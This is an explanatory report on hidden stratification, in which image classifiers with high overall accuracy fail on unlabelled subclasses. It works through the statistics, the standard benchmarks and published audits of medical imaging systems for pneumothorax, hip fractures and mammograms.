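# Hidden subclass failures in classifiers: why overall accuracy misses them, and how they are found and reduced

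## What is a hidden subclass, and when is a failure on it silent?

A chest X-ray classifier may use one label, "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), for both patients already treated with a chest drain and untreated patients. It can score well on the label overall and still miss many of the untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

The untreated patients are a hidden subclass, a distinct kind of case that the labellers did not mark within a coarser label. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues documented the pneumothorax case in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They named the general condition *hidden stratification*, in which a dataset contains unmarked subclasses on which a model performs differently than it does on the whole label. The problem also occurs outside medicine, since almost any label coarse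 enough to be practical groups together things that look different, as "dog" does with Poodles and Dalmatians.

### Terms and notation

A *classifier* takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers train and test it on coarse labels called *superclasses*, each of which contains one or more *subclasses*. The term *group* is broader and covers any set of cases on which researchers measure performance separately. On many benchmarks, a group is one combination of a label and some other attribute, such as blond hair and male sex.

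Most image and text classifiers today are neural networks. The network converts its input into a vector of numbers, called the *features* or *embedding*, and its final layer converts that vector into a score for each label. A classifier with two labels, such as diseased and healthy, also needs a *decision threshold*, the score above which it reports disease. Lowering the threshold catches more sick people but also raises more false alarms among healthy ones.

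*Sensitivity* is the probability that a person with the disease gets a positive result, and *specificity* is the probability that a person without it gets a negative one. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) lists both among the standard measures of a clinical test. Both change with the threshold. The *AUC* is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. It does not change with the threshold, because it depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

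Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, put hidden subclasses into formal terms. Each case $i$ has an input $x_i$, an observed superclass label $y_i$ and a subclass $z_i$ that nobody observes. Every subclass belongs to exactly one superclass, so $z_i$ determines $y_i$: a Poodle is always a dog. The classifier $f$ only has to name the superclass, and it loses nothing by confusing a Poodle with a Dalmatian. Developers can then aim at either of two things. The usual aim is the highest *overall accuracy*, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right:

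$$\max_f \; \Pr\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

The alternative is the highest *worst-subclass accuracy* (or worst-group accuracy, when the sets in question are groups):

$$\max_f \; \min_c \; \Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid z=c\big)$$

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of subclass accuracies, so a classifier that reaches 90% on its worst subclass reaches at least 90% overall. But a classifier that reaches 90% overall can do much worse on some subclasses, and those are the failures this report covers.

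Ordinary training pursues the usual aim by way of a stand-in. Counting right answers gives a learning algorithm nothing smooth to improve, so developers choose a loss function $\ell$, a penalty for each wrong or unconfident answer, and minimise its average over the $n$ training cases:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

This is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. The subclass $z_i$ appears nowhere in it.

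The notation doesn't specify which sets of cases count as subclasses. They can't all count, because any classifier's errors would then form a subclass on which its accuracy is zero. Sohoni and colleagues therefore assume that subclasses are meaningful kinds with some structure in common. In medicine, much of that meaning comes from clinical knowledge, which never provides a complete list of subclasses. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, mention a well-known skin-cancer dataset whose creators described more than 2,000 diagnostic categories. Those categories still left out important visual subsets, such as photographs with a visible skin marker.

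### When a failure is silent

A failure on a subclass is silent when the test set records $y$ but not $z$. Every figure the developers can report then depends only on the classifier's scores and the true superclass labels. Swapping subclass memberships among test cases with the same label can move errors that were spread evenly over all subclasses into a single one, without changing any score or label. Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, AUC and their confidence intervals would stay the same, while worst-subclass accuracy may drop to zero. A larger test set that also lacks $z$ does not help, because it only estimates the average more precisely.

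In a hypothetical case from Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, doctors and an AI system both detect 95% of cancers in a well-run comparison, and 5% of the cancers belong to an aggressive subtype for which any delay drastically shortens life. The doctors have spent years learning to spot that subtype, so the cancers they miss are slow-growing. The system learned cancer as a single class and misses most of the aggressive cases. Even if it missed all of them, its sensitivity would still be 95% as long as it caught every other cancer.

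The same gap in the records undermines the choice of a threshold. A hospital that wants 95% sensitivity will pick the threshold that achieves it on the pooled cases, but this doesn't guarantee 95% on any particular kind of case. Sohoni and colleagues argue, based on a collection of skin-lesion photographs, that the appropriate threshold differs between clusters of images.

Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on which labels the test set has. Once somebody adds subclass labels, the same errors by the same classifier are no longer silent. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon say developers seldom add them because there are always more subclasses to label, and because measuring performance reliably on each one would take more test cases than most projects have for training.

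### Neighbouring problems

Labelled class imbalance is the easiest problem to distinguish from a hidden subclass failure. If one X-ray in a hundred shows a pneumothorax, a program that never reports one is right 99% of the time, but anyone can see that its sensitivity is zero because the rare cases are labelled. Cases in a rare hidden subclass are also scarce, but they have no label of their own. A hidden subclass doesn't have to be rare, though. In the skin-lesion collection just mentioned, roughly half of the benign images contain a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify, and the classifier does worse on the benign images without one.

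Known demographic groups differ from hidden subclasses because they are recorded in the dataset. If a dataset records sex, anyone can detect a failure on women by computing accuracy for women separately. Demographic groups also usually span several labels, whereas a subclass lies within one. Combining a demographic attribute with a label defines a subclass. For example, men appear among both blond and dark-haired people, but blond men are a subclass of "blond". If the dataset did not record sex, that subclass would be hidden.

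A *spurious feature* is a property of inputs that goes with the label in the data but does not make the label true. The chest drain is one example, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give another in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, from the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Crowd workers who wrote the training examples tended to put words like "never" into contradictions. A classifier that relies on such a word will do badly on contradictions without it, so every spurious feature defines subclasses on which a classifier may fail. But many subclass failures involve no spurious feature. A hairline fracture, for example, can be hard to see in an image that contains nothing misleading.

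Finally, a subclass may be missing from the training data. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, built a benchmark for this case from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They grouped the classes into superclasses and treated the original classes as subclasses. ImageNet's own hierarchy groups classes by word meaning, which would have put umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", so they rearranged it by hand to group classes by appearance. They then split the subclasses of each superclass at random into one set for training and one for testing. For example, a network might learn "dog" from Poodles and Terriers and be tested only on Dalmatians. Their four tasks range from 13 broad superclasses with 20 subclasses each to 17 superclasses of living things with four subclasses each.

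Standard networks in most cases lost more than 30% of their accuracy when tested on the unseen subclasses. Human annotators saw example images from two unnamed superclasses and sorted new images between them. Their accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that the task itself stayed the same. Networks that were more accurate on familiar subclasses also kept a larger share of their accuracy on new ones. Retraining only the final layer on images of the new subclasses recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the features the networks had already learned partly carried over.

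A subclass that is absent from the training data is the extreme case of a rare one, but giving more weight to neglected training cases cannot help when the subclass has none. Developers usually test on a set-aside part of their own data, so the subclass is missing there too, and the failure would stay silent even if every case had a subclass label. Most work on hidden stratification concerns subclasses that are present in training but scarce or difficult.

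### Where the idea comes from

Medical researchers described this problem long before it was studied in neural networks. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 1978 warning by Ransohoff and Feinstein that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how well a diagnostic test works in practice. For example, a pregnancy test looks better in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either plainly pregnant or very unlikely to be, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy. In another hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% when researchers compare hospital patients with unrelated controls, but 72% in the general population. With the specificities they assume, a positive result in a family doctor's practice would mean a 78% chance of infection if calculated from the hospital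 figures, but 50% if calculated from the population figures.

Researchers called this "spectrum bias". In *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?*, Mulherin and Miller (2002) proposed the term "spectrum effect" instead and recommended that investigators report sensitivity and specificity separately for each stratum of patients. They regarded sample size as the main obstacle to this, and it still is. The spectrum literature compares settings, while hidden stratification concerns a single dataset. The two are closely related, since a test that misses early pregnancies everywhere has lower overall sensitivity where early pregnancies are common.

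Oakden-Rayner and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in a 2019 preprint, citing spectrum effects as a precedent. They took the word "stratification" from genetics, where unrecognised differences within a population complicate genome analysis. Sohoni and colleagues, in work first released in 2020, introduced the formulation with an unobserved $z$, which gave training methods a definite target.

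### The benchmarks that recur

To measure a hidden failure, researchers need data with known subclasses. They often use the same three image datasets.

Sagawa and colleagues made *Waterbirds* to test group DRO, a training method that minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. When they report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share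 of the training set, so the average mostly reflects accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds.

*CelebA* is a collection of celebrity faces with annotated attributes, and the task is to classify their hair as blond or not blond. Here nobody manipulated the pictures. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, who make up 6% of the blond faces. A classifier can therefore do well on average by treating signs of maleness as evidence against blond hair.

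For the third dataset, *undersampled MNIST* (U-MNIST), Sohoni and colleagues took the standard images of handwritten digits and trained a classifier to tell whether a digit is below five. The ten digits are the subclasses. The researchers removed 95% of the 8s from the training data, so that 8s make up about 1.2% of their superclass. They kept all the 8s in the test set but gave them less weight, because removing 95% there too would have left only 50 to 60. The dataset is a useful contrast to the other two because the 8s are rare but no spurious feature is involved.

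In all three benchmarks, the subclass is hidden only because the experimenters, who have the labels, restrict which methods may use them. This makes the benchmarks easier than practice in one respect, as Sagawa and colleagues point out. A balanced validation set like that of Waterbirds gives a steady signal for tuning a model, whereas a developer who splits off part of a skewed dataset would have to tune on a much noisier signal.

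## Why can a high overall score hide a failing subclass?

Overall accuracy counts every test case once, so a subclass affects it only in proportion to its size. If subclass $c$ has a share $p_c$ of the test cases and accuracy $a_c$, overall accuracy $A$ is

$$A=\sum_c p_c\,a_c, \qquad \sum_c p_c=1$$

If accuracy on a subclass that makes up 5% of the data falls by 10 points, overall accuracy falls by only half a point, which is easy to mistake for noise.

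The same formula gives the worst subclass accuracy that a given $A$ allows. Take one subclass with share $p$ and accuracy $a$, and write $b$ for the accuracy on all other cases, so that $A = pa + (1-p)b$. The lowest possible $a$ goes with the highest possible $b$, and $b$ cannot exceed 1. Therefore

$$a \;\ge\; \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{1-A}{p}\right)$$

If a classifier is 98% accurate overall, its accuracy could be as low as 80% on a subclass that makes up a tenth of the cases and 60% on one that makes up a twentieth. It could be zero on any subclass that makes up 2% or less, because the classifier makes enough errors to cover the whole subclass. Overall accuracy would have to be at least 99.9% to guarantee, by itself, 90% accuracy on a subclass that makes up 1% of the cases.

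Few classifiers concentrate all their errors in one subclass, so the accuracy on most subclasses is well above its floor. But we can't tell from $A$ how far above. The same arithmetic applies to sensitivity among diseased cases and to specificity among healthy ones.

### A worked case: hip fractures

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a neural network that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. It had an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1% on 643 fractures. A radiologist had labelled the fractures by location and appearance. Sensitivity was significantly lower than the overall figure in two of these subclasses (p < 0.01 for both). It was 91.1% on the 81 "cervical" fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% on the 38 fractures labelled subtle.

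Multiplying each location's miss rate by its number of fractures gives the number of fractures missed there. The last column is approximate because the published sensitivities do not correspond exactly to whole numbers of fractures.

| Location | Fractures | Sensitivity | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcapital (just below the head of the thigh bone) | 169 | 0.987 | 2.2 |
| Cervical (through its neck) | 81 | 0.911 | 7.2 |
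| Pertrochanteric (through the bony prominences below the neck) | 319 | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| Subtrochanteric (below those prominences) | 29 | 0.957 | 1.2 |
| All four | 598 | 0.981 | 11.6 |

The four locations cover 598 of the 643 fractures, and their weighted average matches the overall sensitivity of 98.1%. Cervical fractures are 13% of all cases but account for about 7 of the 12 misses. Sensitivity on the other three locations together is 99.1%. The overall figure therefore overstates sensitivity for cervical fractures and slightly understates it for the rest. It could also have been 98.1% with sensitivity as low as 85% for cervical fractures or 68% for subtle ones.

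The fractures are also grouped by displacement (how far the broken parts have moved), in four categories from subtle to severely displaced. These categories cover all 643 fractures, but their weighted average is 0.988 rather than 0.981. The published figures are therefore not fully consistent, and the 90.0% for subtle fractures is slightly less reliable than the 91.1% for cervical ones.

### AUC and the shared threshold

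AUC is a weighted average too, provided that all the positive subclasses share the same negatives. Hip fractures meet this condition, because a healthy hip is not a negative for one type of fracture in particular. Draw one fracture and one healthy hip at random. The fracture belongs to subclass $c$ with probability $w_c$, the subclass's share of the positives, and it then gets the higher score with probability $\mathrm{AUC}_c$. Summing over the subclasses gives

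$$\mathrm{AUC}=\sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{AUC}_c$$

The floor also applies to AUC. With an overall AUC of 0.994, a subclass with 13% of the positives must have an AUC of at least 0.95. Subclass AUCs therefore can't differ much, and in the hip-fracture data they did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, although the sensitivities did.

The two results are compatible because AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, including many that no hospital would use. If the threshold is so low that half of all healthy patients get a false alarm, the network detects every cervical fracture and 95% of the subtle ones. The shortfall on cervical fractures appears at the stricter threshold the developers chose for use. With so few cases, a non-significant difference in AUC is also weak evidence that the AUCs are equal.

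A made-up example shows how large the effect of a shared threshold can be. The scores of healthy patients, patients with obvious disease and patients with a subtle form of it follow bell curves with the same spread. The obvious cases make up 90% of the diseased patients, and their scores are centred four standard deviations above those of the healthy patients. The subtle cases make up the other 10%, and their scores are centred only two standard deviations above. The AUC is 0.998 for the obvious cases and 0.921 for the subtle ones, which gives a weighted average of 0.990. A threshold set to give 95% sensitivity across all diseased patients catches 98.8% of the obvious cases but only about 61% of the subtle ones.

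Demographic groups behave differently because each group has its own healthy patients. A pooled AUC also compares diseased patients from one group with healthy patients from another, so it is no longer an average of the groups' own AUCs. If a classifier gives every patient in one group a slightly higher score, the ranking within that group stays the same, but its healthy patients get more false alarms at a threshold shared with other groups.

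*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 117 chest X-ray classifiers, tested separately at two hospitals. No classifier showed a statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups at either hospital. But the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 at the other, with a median gap of 6. When a subclass of positives shares its negatives with the other subclasses, a downward shift in its scores does lower the AUC, as in the made-up example, but sensitivity can fall far more.

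### How many cases a subclass needs

Even when a test set has subclass labels, a subclass may have too few cases for a reliable measurement. The hip-fracture network's published sensitivity for the 38 subtle fractures was 90.0%, and the closest whole number of detected fractures is 34. If it found 34, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 76% to 96% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. For all 643 fractures, it runs from 97% to 99%.

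Thirty-eight cases are still enough to show that something is wrong. If the true sensitivity on subtle fractures were 98.1%, the chance of four or more misses among 38 would be about 0.6%. But the sample is too small to tell whether the network misses one subtle fracture in 25 or one in four.

In *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) advise developers to choose the widest confidence interval they can accept and calculate the sample size from it before collecting data. They add that each relevant subset must be large enough on its own. A test set large enough to estimate the overall score can therefore be far too small to estimate the scores of its subclasses.

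Suppose a subclass makes up 5% of a superclass, and a classifier gets 85% of it right compared with 95% of everything else. The developers want an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point drop with a test at the usual 5% significance level. Write $a$ for the accuracy on the subclass, $b$ for the accuracy on the rest, $\bar a$ for the accuracy on both together and $r$ for the number of other cases per subclass case. The standard approximation for the number of subclass cases is

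$$n \approx \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{\bar a(1-\bar a)(1+\tfrac{1}{r})}+0.84\sqrt{a(1-a)+\tfrac{b(1-b)}{r}}\Big)^2}{(b-a)^2}$$

With $a = 0.85$, $b = 0.95$, $\bar a = 0.945$ and $r = 19$, this comes to 58 subclass cases, which requires about 1,160 superclass cases, all labeled by subclass. Exact tests require somewhat more. If the superclass is a disease that affects one patient in ten, the developers would have to collect data from about 11,600 unselected patients. If the subclass makes up only 1% of the superclass, the number of superclass cases rises to about 5,400.

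Measuring the size of the drop takes more cases than detecting it. To estimate an accuracy of 85% to within 5 points either way, developers need 196 cases of the subclass. If the subclass makes up 5% of the superclass, that means collecting about 3,900 superclass cases. All these figures are for one subclass chosen in advance, and testing many candidates at once takes more cases.

Unlabelled data can reduce the amount of labelling an audit needs when group membership is recorded. *Reliable fairness auditing* describes an audit of a chest X-ray classifier with 500 images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabelled ones.

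The method in that work, *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025), used both sets and cut the variance of the estimated sensitivity gap between women and men by 61%. Labelling about two and a half times as many images would have had the same effect. But the method requires a record of every patient's sex, and there is no equivalent record of which patients belong to a hidden subclass.

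### Why picking the best-scoring model does not help

Developers usually train many versions of a classifier and keep the one with the best overall score. Two versions that both score 98% can differ in accuracy by up to 20 points on a subclass that makes up 10% of the data, by the floor derived above, and developers can't tell from the overall score which version is better on that subclass.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such differences can arise by accident. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. Which model the developers get may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. Underspecified training gives identically trained models different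 defects, whereas they should all share the same defect if it comes from a spurious feature that really does improve average accuracy.

Researchers trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the 50 copies. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

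Pixelated images are a new kind of input, though, rather than a subclass of the original test set. An experiment with ten identically trained classifiers of skin conditions is closer to a test of subclasses. Accuracy varied more from classifier to classifier within some skin types than it did overall. Small groups vary more by chance alone, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images to estimate how much variation chance would produce. Chance readily explained the variation for three of the four skin types they tested. It explained the variation less well (p = 0.03) for the fourth, which had 798 images, about a fifth of the test set. The researchers call this result exploratory, and one such p-value among four tests is modest evidence.

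More recent work has not settled how large the effect is on subclasses. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care across 158 patient subgroups chosen in advance. In nine subgroups, the gap between the models' AUCs was distinguishable from the minimum he had set as clinically relevant, but only one of the nine, patients with cardiac diagnoses, had enough cases for adequate statistical power. Some of the disagreement may also reflect a weaker model, because one model's overall AUC was almost 0.05 below the best candidate's, more than his limit of 0.02 for treating models as equally good.

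Variation between random seeds also makes the overall ranking of methods less reliable. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected medical-imaging studies in which the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points, and used 1 point in their simulations. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the one that leads by 1 point has roughly a one-in-four chance of being the worse method, even on an unlimited test set. The researchers suspect that the problem is worse within subgroups but did not test this.

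A real gain in overall accuracy can come with a loss on a subclass. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six image datasets and plotted accuracy on a majority group against accuracy on a minority group. In their main set-up, the majority group makes up 90% of the training distribution, so overall accuracy on that distribution is 0.9 times majority accuracy plus 0.1 times minority accuracy. A 1-point gain on the majority therefore offsets a 9-point loss on the minority.

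The models' majority and minority accuracies followed a curve rather than a straight line. On the three datasets with a spurious feature, including Waterbirds, the curve was pronounced, and along part of it models with higher majority accuracy had lower minority accuracy. On the three datasets without one, models with higher overall accuracy tended to do better on the minority too. Choosing a model by overall score can therefore work reasonably well for a subclass that is merely rare, but developers who haven't identified the subclass can't tell whether it is merely rare or also affected by a spurious feature.

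These results complicate an earlier, more optimistic finding that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data almost linearly across many models and datasets. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) concluded that where this relationship holds, developers can simply pick the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate within parts of new data. They trained 1,800 chest X-ray models on data from several hospital systems and tested them on data from another. Across the models, accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the new data had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the new X-rays with the lowest possible correlation, using some of the models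 for the search and others to check the result. On a subset with 77% of the new X-rays, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the familiar data tended to do worse on that subset.

An optimiser picked that subset, and it need not match any kind of case that a doctor would recognise. But neither chance nor general difficulty explains the reversal, because random subsets kept the positive correlation and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero. The extent of the reversal varied widely between datasets. On one collection of drawings and photographs, the researchers could produce a clear reversal only in subsets with less than a tenth of the test images. They found no reversal in vision-language models, which match images with text, when the models had no further training on the task, but they caution that such models may have seen the test images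 before.

Choosing a model by its accuracy on the subclass avoids these problems only if the validation set, which developers use to compare models, contains enough cases of that subclass. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that with two minority cases in the validation set, an extensive search may select a model that classified both correctly by luck. A model that is right half the time on the minority has a one-in-four chance of classifying both correctly. Among 20 such models with independent errors, at least one will almost certainly do so.

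## How large are the failures where someone has looked?

The floor on subclass accuracy is only a worst case. Published audits, which measure performance on each subclass, have found anything from no detectable gap to one of almost 80 points. Researchers tend to audit datasets where they expect trouble, so these results are better evidence of how large the failures can get than of how common they are.

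### Photographs with a full set of subclass labels

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 small photographs sorted into 20 superclasses of five subclasses each. The superclass "large carnivores", for example, contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. All subclasses have the same number of images, so none is rare. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network to predict only the superclass, then measured its accuracy on each subclass. Most superclasses contained a subclass with far lower accuracy than the superclass as a whole, and the largest gaps exceeded 30 percentage points.

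Some of this spread is due to chance, because the standard test set has only 100 images per subclass. To estimate how much, the researchers shuffled the subclass labels within each superclass, so that "bear" became a random fifth of the large carnivores, and measured accuracy again. The variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average. Only chance could produce the variance that remained, so about a third of the original variance could be chance, and the rest reflects real differences between kinds of image.

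The largest gaps are far too large to be due to chance. At an accuracy of 80%, an estimate from 100 images has a standard error of 4 points. With 100 subclasses, sampling error could easily put many estimates off by 5 points, but it would not put any of them 30 points too low.

A superclass's name does not always make clear which subclasses lower its accuracy. The network scored 69% on marine mammals overall but 78% on dolphins, so it averaged only about 67% on the other four kinds. CIFAR-100 may also exaggerate the problem, since some of its superclasses group images by meaning rather than appearance. Its "large natural outdoor scenes" include both forests and seas, which look less alike than most cases that share a medical diagnosis.

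### Two X-ray datasets

In medicine, coarse labels often come from routine hospital work. MURA is a collection of limb X-rays that radiologists labelled "normal" or "abnormal" as part of that work. The abnormal ones include fractures, implanted metal, bone tumours and degenerative joint disease (the gradual wearing down of a joint). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 MURA cases and tested it on 714 others, using subclass labels that a radiologist added later.

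They also audited a classifier trained on CXR14, which has 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and labels for 14 findings, including pneumothorax. The classifier was an existing network built to reproduce CheXNet, a well-known published system. While looking through the classifier's errors, a radiologist noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed often had no chest drain. He then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was present.

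| Positive cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| MURA, all abnormal | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| MURA, implanted metal | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MURA, degenerative disease | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| CXR14, all pneumothorax | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| CXR14, with a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| CXR14, without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Every subclass AUC in the table differs significantly from the overall AUC for its dataset (p < 0.05).

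In MURA, the network does worst on the most common subclass, degenerative disease, which accounts for 43% of the abnormal cases. It ranks implanted metal almost perfectly, although metal accounts for only 11%. Metal shows up as a bright, sharply defined shape, whereas joint wear can be subtle. The original labels also missed many cases of degenerative disease, so the network was trained on many worn joints labelled as normal. Only 60% of the cases in which the later reviewer saw degenerative disease had been labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with fractures.

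Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure would harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. They suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would give the least important subclasses the worst labels.

The CXR14 failure is much more serious. Doctors already know about the pneumothorax in patients with a drain, because they are treating it. But a patient without a drain is in danger if a doctor relies on a false negative and sends them home. The classifier's practical value depends almost entirely on these untreated cases, which make up only a fifth of the pneumothoraces in the test set.

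The sensitivities in the table are for a threshold so low that half of the X-rays without a pneumothorax trigger a false alarm. Even at that threshold, the network misses 15% of the pneumothoraces without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one.

These published figures do not quite add up. With a drain in 80% of the cases, the two subclass AUCs should average

$$0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.77 \approx 0.91,$$

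but the reported overall AUC is 0.87. The paper does not explain the difference. A drain share of about 59% would produce the reported AUC, and a share of about 64% would produce the reported overall sensitivity. The 80% may therefore describe a somewhat different set of cases. Another possibility is that the researchers compared each subclass with different X-rays without a pneumothorax, in which case the AUCs need not average at all. MURA has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. If 43% of the positives have an AUC of 0.76, the overall AUC can't exceed 0.90, but the reported figure is 0.91. Neither problem comes close to explaining away the gaps between subclasses.

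The paper also reports a positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) of 0.90 for cases with a drain and 0.60 for cases without. If both figures count the same false alarms, this comparison overstates the failure. Cases with a drain are four times as common, so a classifier that detected both kinds equally well would still score only 0.69 on cases without one. The AUCs are better evidence because they don't depend on how common each subclass is.

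It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the drain itself. Drains are easy to recognise, but small untreated pneumothoraces are also subtle, and radiologists commonly miss them. The classifier might do worse on them even if it ignored drains. However, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports the same pattern in separate groups of patients. CheXNet did poorly on pneumothoraces without chest drains, and its results improved as the share of cases with drains rose.

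### A pneumothorax classifier without the gap

Classifiers can do much better on untreated cases. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems whose developers excluded every image with a drain and marked the location of each pneumothorax for training. Both systems reached an AUC above 0.94, although the patients were X-rayed lying on their backs, which makes a pneumothorax harder to see.

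A commercial system, Annalise CXR, has passed a more direct test. It was trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, *BMJ Open*, 2021) examined its performance. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled 2,557 examinations from Australia and the United States for pneumothorax and for most of the subgroups of interest. Annalise.ai, which makes the product, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were its employees or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, one of the other two, declared no competing interests.

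For simple pneumothorax, the less dangerous of two types in the study, the system's AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a drain. It was 0.979 among patients without fractures and 0.983 among those without air trapped under the skin, two other signs that often accompany a pneumothorax. The lowest AUC was 0.968, for patients who were not upright. For tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest pushes the heart and windpipe to one side, every AUC was at least 0.995.

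Before the analysis, the researchers decided to treat a drop of up to 0.05 in AUC as clinically unimportant. That margin is generous for a system with an AUC of 0.98, but the result for patients without a drain doesn't depend on it, because the confidence interval for the difference from the overall AUC runs from −0.002 to +0.011. A drop of 0.10, like the one in the CXR14 audit, would have been clearly visible.

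The sample is small, though, with only 65 simple pneumothoraces without a drain. The paper also gives two different counts of all simple pneumothoraces, 162 in the text and 166 in a table. The test data came from the same population as the training data, so the results might not carry over to other hospitals. The researchers also compared subgroups only by AUC, which can hide differences in sensitivity, as it did for the hip fractures.

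Seah and colleagues credit the result to detailed training labels. The 124 labelled findings included drains, fractures and air under the skin, so these subgroups were not hidden from the developers. Patient position was the only subgroup characteristic without a training label, and performance dropped most among patients who were not upright. The researchers call this circumstantial evidence, because a pneumothorax is also less conspicuous, and sometimes invisible, when the patient is lying down. Testing their explanation would have required training a second copy of the network on the same images with coarser labels. The study is good evidence that developers can avoid the drain failure, but without that comparison it only weakly supports detailed labels as the reason this system avoided it.

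### Mammograms and pedestrians

A more recent audit, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (Woo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found a large gap in a network with a high overall score. The researchers trained the network to tell normal mammogram patches from patches that a radiologist had flagged as suspicious. On 13,390 test patches from 5,404 patients, its AUC was 0.975 and its sensitivity was 92.7%.

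The network detected about 94% or 95% of lumps, calcium deposits and asymmetries between the breasts, but only 81.0%, give or take 4 points, of architectural distortions, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. It missed 19% of the distortions and between 6% and 7% of all other suspicious patches.

The abstract gives a risk ratio of 1.037, which would mean that distortion raises the risk of a miss by about 4%, but this is inconsistent with the sensitivities. Woo and colleagues also give an odds ratio of 2.6, adjusted for race, age, breast density and other findings, which is consistent with the sensitivities. With a miss rate of 6% for other patches, that odds ratio corresponds to a risk ratio of about 2.4. Entering 94% instead of 6% in the same conversion gives 1.037, so the published figure is probably a calculation error.

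Among normal patches, the odds of a false alarm were 3.9 times as high in extremely dense breasts as in almost entirely fatty ones. Race and age no longer predicted false alarms once the researchers accounted for the other characteristics, so anyone auditing one characteristic at a time would have wrongly attributed false alarms to race and age.

Only about 3% of the distortions in the test set had a cancer diagnosis, and most had never been biopsied, so a missed distortion was not necessarily a missed cancer. The audit therefore measured how well the network agreed with the radiologists who had flagged the patches. All the images came from one institution, and a complete detection system that analyzes images of the whole breast might behave differently.

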